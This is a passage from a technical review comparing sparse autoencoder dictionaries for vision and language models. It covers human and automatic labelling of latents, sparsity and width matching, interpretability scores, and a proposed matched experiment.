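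Text collections have the same effect. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons in the language model BERT whose top sentences seemed to share one simple concept, until the researchers tried another collection and found a different pattern. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. For both images and text, the remedy is to look at the top examples from more than one collection. The problem may be more common in vision, where researchers often use labelled photographs of single objects, than in language, where they usually run SAEs on broad web text.

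### How consistently people name units

MILAN's training data is the largest set of human descriptions of visual units in this literature. It covers about 20,000 neurons from seven image models, with three people describing each neuron. The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. The average score for two people describing the same neuron was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the model.

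Some of this disagreement is only in the wording, as when one person wrote "antique cars" and another wrote "carriages and old cars". But for another neuron, three people who had seen the same 15 images wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The first describes a polysemantic neuron, the second a single concept of shape, and the third a single kind of animal.

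MILAN's descriptions were closer to the human ones than people's were to each other. On four classifiers it hadn't trained on, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, while people scored between 0.17 and 0.27. A program can do this by learning the most typical wording, so agreement with people is a rather weak test of whether a description is right.

People agree much more when they only have to accept or reject an interpretation than when they have to invent one. For text latents, *From Input to Output* reports that two annotators gave the same verdict on 92.5% of 40 interpretations. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The 76% to 91% in *Network Dissection* comes from a similar task with images. These studies are nine years apart and cover different kinds of units, so the small difference between their results is weak evidence about whether images or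 text are easier to judge.

People can also agree on a label that is too general to identify a latent. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined an expert's labels for 722 latents in two language models. The expert used only 235 different labels and gave 101 latents the same one, "plural nouns", while noting that some of these fire in algebra and others in scientific contexts. Similarly, many people could agree on "birds" for the bird latent without distinguishing it from other latents that fire on birds.

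### Automatic names for image latents

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, state that vision has no equivalent of the automatic labelling that language models provide for text. They instead used the attributes that come with the bird photographs in CUB. The top images for one of their CLIP latents showed several species of gull, which shared all of the annotated attributes, so the attributes couldn't show whether the latent responded to grey backs, white bellies or gulls as a whole.

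In CUB, the latent fired on 97% of western gull photographs, but also on 77% each of the least tern and mallard photographs. It fired on almost no warblers or hummingbirds. "Gulls" is therefore too narrow a name, and something like "water birds" may be closer. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe a second latent as responding to a white throat and dark eyes in unrelated species. Four of the five classes that activated it most often were kingfishers, so it could equally be responding to the kingfisher's head.

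MILAN labelled visual neurons automatically in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues used a multimodal model to explain latents in 2024, so the claim that vision lacks automatic labelling was already too strong in 2025. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a version of CLIP with built-in sparse features that respond to both images and words. The researchers name each feature after the words that activate it most, out of a vocabulary of 98,619, so they need no judge.

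Naming an image latent by the words that activate it works well when the concept has a word, and less well otherwise. One latent responds to images of British money, buildings and food, but the words that activate it are mostly names of cities. A person can infer "British" from them, but the list alone would suggest a latent for cities. Multimodal judges can write more general descriptions, but these are often too vague for fine distinctions, as Gu and colleagues found with birds. Image latents can now be named automatically, but the quality of the names remains a problem.

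### Predicting new activations

People can name a latent's concept well and still predict its activations poorly. Participants in Chiaburu and colleagues' survey found it harder to predict activations than to name the concepts. Seven of the 16 correctly identified all or nearly all of the images in which the latent was inactive, and they had written more detailed descriptions than the rest. The name "branches" is enough to identify the concept, but it doesn't specify whether twigs or tree trunks count.

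Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that people's predictions also get much worse when the test images are less extreme. This harder test would be unfair if a neuron's weaker activations reflected a different behaviour. They checked for this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak for the strongest images. A different behaviour is therefore less likely but still possible, because two concepts can produce overlapping ranges of activation.

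The evidence that people and model judges make the same predictions is better for text. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the task of the automatic judge, GPT-5-mini, on 30 latents from Gemma-2-2B. Each made 450 predictions, and their answers matched the model's 97.3% of the time. If most of the passages were inactive, as in SAEBench's test, two judges who nearly always answer "no" would also agree very often. The correlation of 0.74 between human and model scores is more informative and shows fairly good agreement, though on a small sample of latents. Neither figure measures how often the people were right.

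Text probably makes a latent easier to judge, because an explanation can quote the exact words that matter and a judge can test it on new sentences with very little effort. Labelling methods for text also routinely use negative examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, gives the labelling model ten documents that activate a latent and ten that don't. Images with low activation helped Gu and colleagues' judge in the same way.

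The choice of negatives matters more than their number. Most random ImageNet photographs contain neither a bird nor a branch, so a judge can reject them correctly under all four readings of the bird latent. Random web text is just as uninformative about the legal latent. In either medium, a latent can therefore score high against random negatives even if its name is wrong or it responds to birds or branches separately. Photographs of squirrels on branches and birds on wires make a much harder and fairer test.

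## Comparing vision and language dictionaries at matched sparsity and width

A gap in scores between image and text latents could come from the judge or from the dictionaries. Both MS and text scores change with L0 and width, so a fair comparison has to hold these constant. There are several ways to hold them constant, and they conflict with each other.

### What can be held constant

Researchers can match sparsity per vector or per input. Suppose an SAE for a language model and an SAE for patch tokens both have an L0 of 32. A passage of 32 tokens then has 1,024 activations in total, while an image of 196 patches has 6,272. To match the passage's total, the patch SAE would need an L0 of about 5. An SAE on CLS tokens has only one vector per image, so it would need an L0 of 1,024, which is more than the 768 dimensions of the CLS vector in a Base-sized transformer.

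Width can mean the number of latents or the expansion factor. With an expansion factor of 16, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 36,864 latents and one for CLIP's 768-dimensional output has 12,288. At the same L0, the average latent in the smaller dictionary fires three times as often, and a latent that fires more often is usually broader. Giving both SAEs 12,288 latents would make their average firing rates equal, but the language SAE would have an expansion factor of about 5.

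Dead latents also complicate width, because two dictionaries with the same number of latents can differ greatly in how many ever fire. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for interpreting vision models, trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on the CLS tokens of every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. Only 2.5% of the latents (about 1,250) ever fired in layer 2, compared with nearly all of them in layer 11.

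Adjusting an SAE to match another's R² also changes its L0. Joseph and colleagues also trained SAEs on CLIP's patch tokens. The one for layer 9 explained 99% of the variance with an L0 of 855, while the one for layer 10, trained with a much stronger sparsity penalty, explained 72% with an L0 of 89. Even at equal R², two dictionaries may not be equally complete, because R² depends mostly on whatever varies most in the activations. In *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, a public set of SAEs for a larger CLIP model, patches near the edge of the image were easier to reconstruct than those in the middle, presumably because they show less of the main object. The R² of a vision SAE may therefore depend on how much background the photographs contain.

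Language-model researchers often measure how much of the model's performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. This measure works poorly for CLIP. One of Joseph and colleagues' SAEs recovered 136% of the performance, so the model did slightly better with the reconstruction than with the original activations. The percentage is not very informative, because deleting that layer's output raised the loss only from 6.762 to 6.768.

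Matching training data and depth has the same problem. Each SAE in the public CLIP suite was trained on 1.2 billion vectors from 4.5 million images. An SAE trained on CLS tokens would need 1.2 billion images for the same number of vectors. Layers at the same relative depth may also have quite different functions, since the last layer of a language model prepares a prediction of the next word, while the last layer of an image encoder prepares a summary of a picture.

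### Active latents per patch and per token

Joseph and colleagues made the best-known comparison of sparsity. Their SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32 have roughly 500 or more active latents per patch, while the SAEs they cite for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, have between 12 and 74 per token. Both models use 768-dimensional vectors, so dimension doesn't explain the difference. Joseph and colleagues describe the explained variance as comparable, but they give no figure for the GPT-2 SAEs, and 11 of their 12 SAEs trained only on patches explain 99% of the variance, which is a demanding target.

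They offer four possible explanations: images may contain denser information than text, an image has far fewer patches than a text has tokens, CLS tokens and patches behave differently, and the training methods were designed for language. They propose corrections for the smaller number of patches and for the difference between CLS tokens and patches, and these bring the numbers closer together.

The first correction divides CLIP's 500 activations per patch by 20, because GPT-2 can take 1,024 tokens at once and CLIP ViT-B/32 has only about 50 vectors per image. The result, 25 per patch, is well within the range for GPT-2. In effect, this compares total activations per input, which are about 25,000 for an image and between 12,000 and 76,000 for a full GPT-2 context. But it assumes that one image is equivalent to about 750 words of text. If a 50-token caption is the better equivalent, no correction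 is needed and the tenfold gap remains. If GPT-2 could take 8,192 tokens, the same method would give about 3 per patch with no change to CLIP.

The second correction concerns an SAE trained on the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator. This SAE has 122,631 active latents on a single CLS token. Joseph and colleagues reduce this to 479 per patch, evidently by dividing by 256 patches, and then to 120 by adjusting for GPT-2's 1,024 tokens. This treats the CLS token as 256 separate vectors, but the SAE reconstructs only one. That vector has far fewer than 122,631 dimensions, so the code isn't sparse in any useful sense. Even the corrected value of 120 is above the GPT-2 range.

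The fourth explanation, about training methods, has the best support. For CLS tokens, Joseph and colleagues trained both ordinary SAEs with a sparsity penalty and TopK SAEs with K = 64. The table shows four of the 12 layers.

| Layer | L0, ordinary SAE | Explained variance, ordinary | Explained variance, TopK (L0 = 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 314 | 85% | 96% |
| 4 | 681 | 95% | 94% |
| 8 | 623 | 76% | 87% |
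| 11 | 386 | 65% | 84% |

In 10 of the 12 layers, the TopK SAE explained at least as much variance as the ordinary one, and in the other two it explained one percentage point less. Reconstructing CLS tokens therefore doesn't require hundreds of active latents. The ordinary SAEs probably had so many because their sparsity penalty was close to zero, with a coefficient as low as 10⁻¹² in one layer.

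Joseph and colleagues don't report explained variance for their TopK SAEs on patches, but Chiaburu and colleagues provide some evidence from other encoders. Their matching pursuit SAEs used 100 latents per patch and reached an R² between 0.89 and 0.99 on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. Their plain SAEs used about 6,100 latents per patch and did only slightly better, at 0.93 to 0.99. So reconstructing patches doesn't generally seem to require 500 active latents, though CLIP ViT-B/32 could still be an exception, since these results come from different encoders and fairly small image collections.

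Joseph and colleagues also saw polysemantic latents in their TopK SAEs with K = 64 and K = 128, and suggest that vision may need a higher K. This is plausible, because an SAE that can't use enough latents may merge concepts that often occur together. But they don't report how many latents were polysemantic, and in other work monosemanticity scores mostly fall as K rises, as mean MS did in Pach and colleagues' dictionaries, though MS also favours sparse latents for reasons other than monosemanticity. Language dictionaries also contain polysemantic latents at these sparsities, so this observation doesn't show that vision dictionaries are less monosemantic.

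### The 0.35 for images and the 0.15 for text

Using their caption-based version of simulation, Chiaburu and colleagues got a mean score of 0.35 for a plain SAE on DINOv2, tested on bird photographs. They list this beside a value of about 0.15 for text, from the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues, and conclude that their vision SAEs compare favourably with those for language models. The two studies share the basic simulation procedure, and both values are for the final layer, but almost everything else differs.

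The models used as judges were released several years apart. Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, both explained the image latents and predicted their activations, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did this for text. More recent text scores are much higher than 0.15. If Chiaburu and colleagues had used the scores from van der Ben and colleagues, which averaged at least 0.57, text would have scored much higher than images. Their table also lists a score of about 0.66 for a protein model, judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but few people would take this as evidence that proteins are easier to interpret than birds.

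The prediction tasks also differ, because the judge predicts 160 numbers for an image latent, each an average over a sixteenth of a picture, and 640 for a text latent, one for each token. Averaging smooths out sharp local activations, which probably makes the image task easier, but captions lose information, which makes it harder. The two scores don't show which effect is larger.

The value of 0.35 covers only the 100 latents with the highest average activation. The text value comes from 150 latents, which Cunningham and colleagues didn't choose this way. Scores also varied by layer. On DINOv2, the mean was 0.40 in layer 5, 0.30 in layer 8 and 0.35 in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues found the clearest advantage for SAE latents in early layers, so the final layer is probably unfavourable for text.

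The vision SAE is also barely sparse. The table compares it with three other dictionaries that have exactly 12,288 latents. The first three are from Chiaburu and colleagues, who report results for DINOv2's patch tokens on bird photographs. The last is the ×16 Matryoshka SAE that Pach and colleagues trained on the last layer of CLIP, mainly on CLS tokens.

| SAE | Active latents per vector | Share of vectors that activate the average latent | R² | Caption-based score |
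|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6,159 | 50% | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| TopK | 2,415 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.8% | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Matryoshka, K = 20 | 20 | 0.16% | 0.78 | Not measured |

The plain SAE has about 300 times as many active latents per vector as the Matryoshka SAE of the same width, and 16 times as many as a DINOv2 patch vector has dimensions (384). The likely cause is that Chiaburu and colleagues normalise each latent's input to average zero over a batch, so ReLU leaves about half of the values positive unless the sparsity penalty pushes them down. With a coefficient of 10⁻⁵, the penalty seems to have been too weak to do that, since the share of active latents is within half a percentage point of 50% for all three encoders and all three datasets.

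The score of 0.35 doesn't depend on this lack of sparsity, because the matching pursuit SAE gets the same score with 100 active latents, and it would be the better dictionary to compare with text. The TopK SAE scores only 0.16 on the same encoder and photographs, about the same as the text value. Whether vision scores higher than text therefore depends on the kind of vision SAE, even with the same judge.

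### One dictionary for both modalities

Some researchers avoid matching two dictionaries by training a single SAE on a model that processes both images and text. The same latent then has top-activating images and top-activating passages, and the SAE's width, layer and training are the same for both.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five layers of the language model in the chatbot LLaVA-NeXT, using 1.5 billion image and text tokens from a collection of captioned images. The SAEs had about 32,000 latents and an average L0 of 5. Expert raters looked at images and passages from each tenth of a latent's activation range. They interpreted the images and the text separately, or said they couldn't, and then judged whether the two interpretations matched.

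The raters found latents and neurons highly interpretable in all five layers, with latents only slightly ahead. They more often judged that a unit meant the same thing in images and text if it came from a later layer. Because the same people rated the same latents, neither the dictionary nor the choice of raters can explain a difference between images and text. But the sample is small. Rajaram and colleagues describe taking 25 latents and 50 neurons from each layer, or 375 units in all, but give the total as 250. If 20 of 25 latents in a layer are interpretable, the 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 91%, so a sample this size could reveal only a large gap between images and text.

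The layers are also less well matched than they look. When Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero after layer 12, the coherence of the model's answers barely changed. They infer that the model has already moved the image information into its text tokens by then. If so, the image activations rated in layers 16, 20 and 24 are vectors the model hardly uses any more, while it still uses the text vectors in those layers.

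A shared dictionary also does not necessarily reconstruct image and text tokens equally well. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced only the image-token activations in LLaVA-NeXT with SAE reconstructions, the model lost little accuracy on three sets of questions about images. When they replaced the text-token activations as well, accuracy fell almost to chance. They attribute this to the difference between the captions they trained on and multiple-choice questions.

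In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) show that L0 can differ between modalities too. They connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2B by training a single linear layer, leaving both models unchanged, and ran Gemma's image tokens through the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained only on text. Reconstruction error and the number of active latents levelled off only around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the SAEs represent images less accurately and less sparsely, so a low score for an image latent there might only mean that the SAE doesn't fit image tokens.

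A dictionary shared by images and text can also act as two separate dictionaries. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that in standard SAEs trained on four vision-language models, including CLIP and SigLIP, images and text activate different sets of latents. Matching pursuit SAEs learned more latents that respond to both. But even in these SAEs, *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) describes image-only latents that almost never fire on text, and fire weakly and with no apparent pattern when they do. Scoring such a latent on its top text passages would lower the average score for text without showing that text concepts are more mixed. A fair average should include only latents that fire often enough in both modalities.

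Two studies of shared dictionaries report numerical scores. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK SAE on the final outputs of CLIP's image and text encoders. Liao and colleagues trained theirs inside the chatbot Qwen2.5-VL, and their scores cover the plain SAE's multimodal latents at four layers.

| Score | SAE | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity gain (Yan and colleagues) | 1,024 latents, K = 32 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
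| Win rate (Yan and colleagues) | 1,024 latents, K = 32 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| MS (Liao and colleagues) | Expansion factor 32, K = 256 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.86 to 0.87 |

Yan and colleagues take a latent's top 20 images and compare each pair's similarity, S₊, with that of a random pair, S₋. The similarity gain is the average of

$$\frac{S_+ - S_-}{S_-},$$

and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which S₊ is larger, so chance is 0.5. They do the same for text. By the first measure, text is more than four times as good as images. By the second, the two are practically equal.

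The win rate is more trustworthy than the similarity gain, which depends heavily on the embeddings. Yan and colleagues used a vision transformer to compare images and a separate sentence encoder to compare texts. If random images had a similarity of 0.30 and random texts 0.05, a gain of 0.17 would bring the top images to 0.351, and a gain of 0.74 would bring the top texts to 0.087. The images would have improved more in absolute terms (0.051 against 0.037) despite their much smaller relative gain. Yan and colleagues introduced the win rate because the two modalities have different scales.

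A win rate of 0.6 is low for both. With 32 of 1,024 latents active on each input, the average latent fires on about 3% of inputs, so many latents may be broad. The average also includes latents that respond mainly to the other modality. For images, the SAE had a lower win rate than CLIP's neurons (0.65) but a higher similarity gain (0.17 against 0.11), so whether the SAE helped depends on the measure.

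Liao and colleagues conclude from their scores that monosemantic concepts are inherently harder for SAEs to learn in vision. They used one encoder, SigLIP 2, for both modalities, which is better than using two. But an encoder can be more anisotropic for text than for images, and Filus and Pokuciński found that anisotropy raises MS considerably. The texts were also unusually uniform, because one model wrote them all as one-sentence image descriptions. If random texts had a similarity of 0.8 and random images 0.3, subtracting these baselines and rescaling would lower the text score from 0.87 to 0.35 and the image score from 0.50 to 0.29, shrinking the gap from 0.37 to 0.06.

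Those baselines are invented, and Liao and colleagues don't report the real ones. The text baseline may be high, because the plain SAE's average text score stays between 0.86 and 0.87 in all four layers, both for latents that respond to images and text and for those that respond only to text. Scores would be this close together if the baseline accounted for most of their value, though an average over thousands of latents should be fairly stable anyway.

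Comparing images and text on the same latent doesn't hold the concept constant either. Depending on the layer, 66% to 77% of the plain SAE's interpretable latents were multimodal, but the judge found their image and text explanations consistent in only 29% to 33% of cases, so for most of these latents the comparison is between different concepts.

### A matched experiment

No study from 2026 or earlier appears to compare separately trained vision and language dictionaries with sparsity, width and judge all matched. Such a study is feasible with small models:

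| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M |
| Image encoders | CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 Base |
| Inputs | Passages of 196 tokens and images of 196 patches |
| SAEs | BatchTopK with 12,288 latents, at L0 = 20, 50, 100 and 200 |
| Layers | 3, 6 and 9 |
| Training | 500 million vectors per SAE, three runs each |
| Judge | One multimodal model, with people repeating part of the test |
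| Controls | Untrained SAEs, and SAEs trained on models with random weights |

All four models have 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, so the SAEs match in both the number of latents and the expansion factor. Each passage has as many tokens as each image has patches, so L0 matches per input as well as per vector. A passage and an image may still contain different numbers of concepts, which nobody knows how to measure. Using two vision models and two language models would help show whether a gap comes from images themselves or from one model's training. DINOv2 is useful here because it learned without captions.

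R² can't be fixed at the same time as L0, but the four sparsity levels give a curve for each model, so researchers could compare scores at equal L0 and again at equal R². If vision dictionaries do worse in one comparison and better in the other, then which kind of dictionary is more monosemantic depends on whether L0 or R² is matched. The comparison should also pair latents that fire about equally often, since rare latents tend to be narrower.

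The judge would see examples from a latent's full activation range, with the active tokens or patches marked, and write an explanation. It would then use the explanation to choose which of two new inputs activates the latent more, so guessing gives 50% in both modalities. The inactive input would be random in half of the questions and, because random inputs are too easy to rule out, would activate latents with similar directions in the other half. If accuracies vary between latents with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, testing 1,000 latents per dictionary would give a margin of error of about 2 points on the difference between two dictionaries.

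A judge used for both images and text may be better at one than the other. Researchers could measure this by merging pairs of unrelated latents, taking the larger of the two activations on each input, to create latents that are certain to be mixed. Suppose that merging lowers accuracy from 80% to 65% for text but only from 75% to 72% for images. The test would then be poor at detecting mixed image latents, and the 5-point gap between the unmerged latents would be weak evidence of a difference in monosemanticity. The gap would be much stronger evidence if merging had about the same effect in both modalities.

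Vision and language dictionaries are best compared by their gains over the controls. Models with random weights are especially useful controls, because the structure of the inputs may well contribute more to the score in one modality than in the other.

A first step that needs less compute could reuse the public CLIP suite, whose SAEs have 65,536 latents and K = 32 and cover all 257 tokens of each image. The suite lists an expansion factor of 16, but vectors in this CLIP model have 1,024 dimensions, so the factor is actually 64. Pythia-410M also has 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional vectors, so training TopK SAEs on it with the same settings would provide the language dictionaries. This would match only one sparsity level, but it would be a fairer comparison than 0.35 against 0.15.
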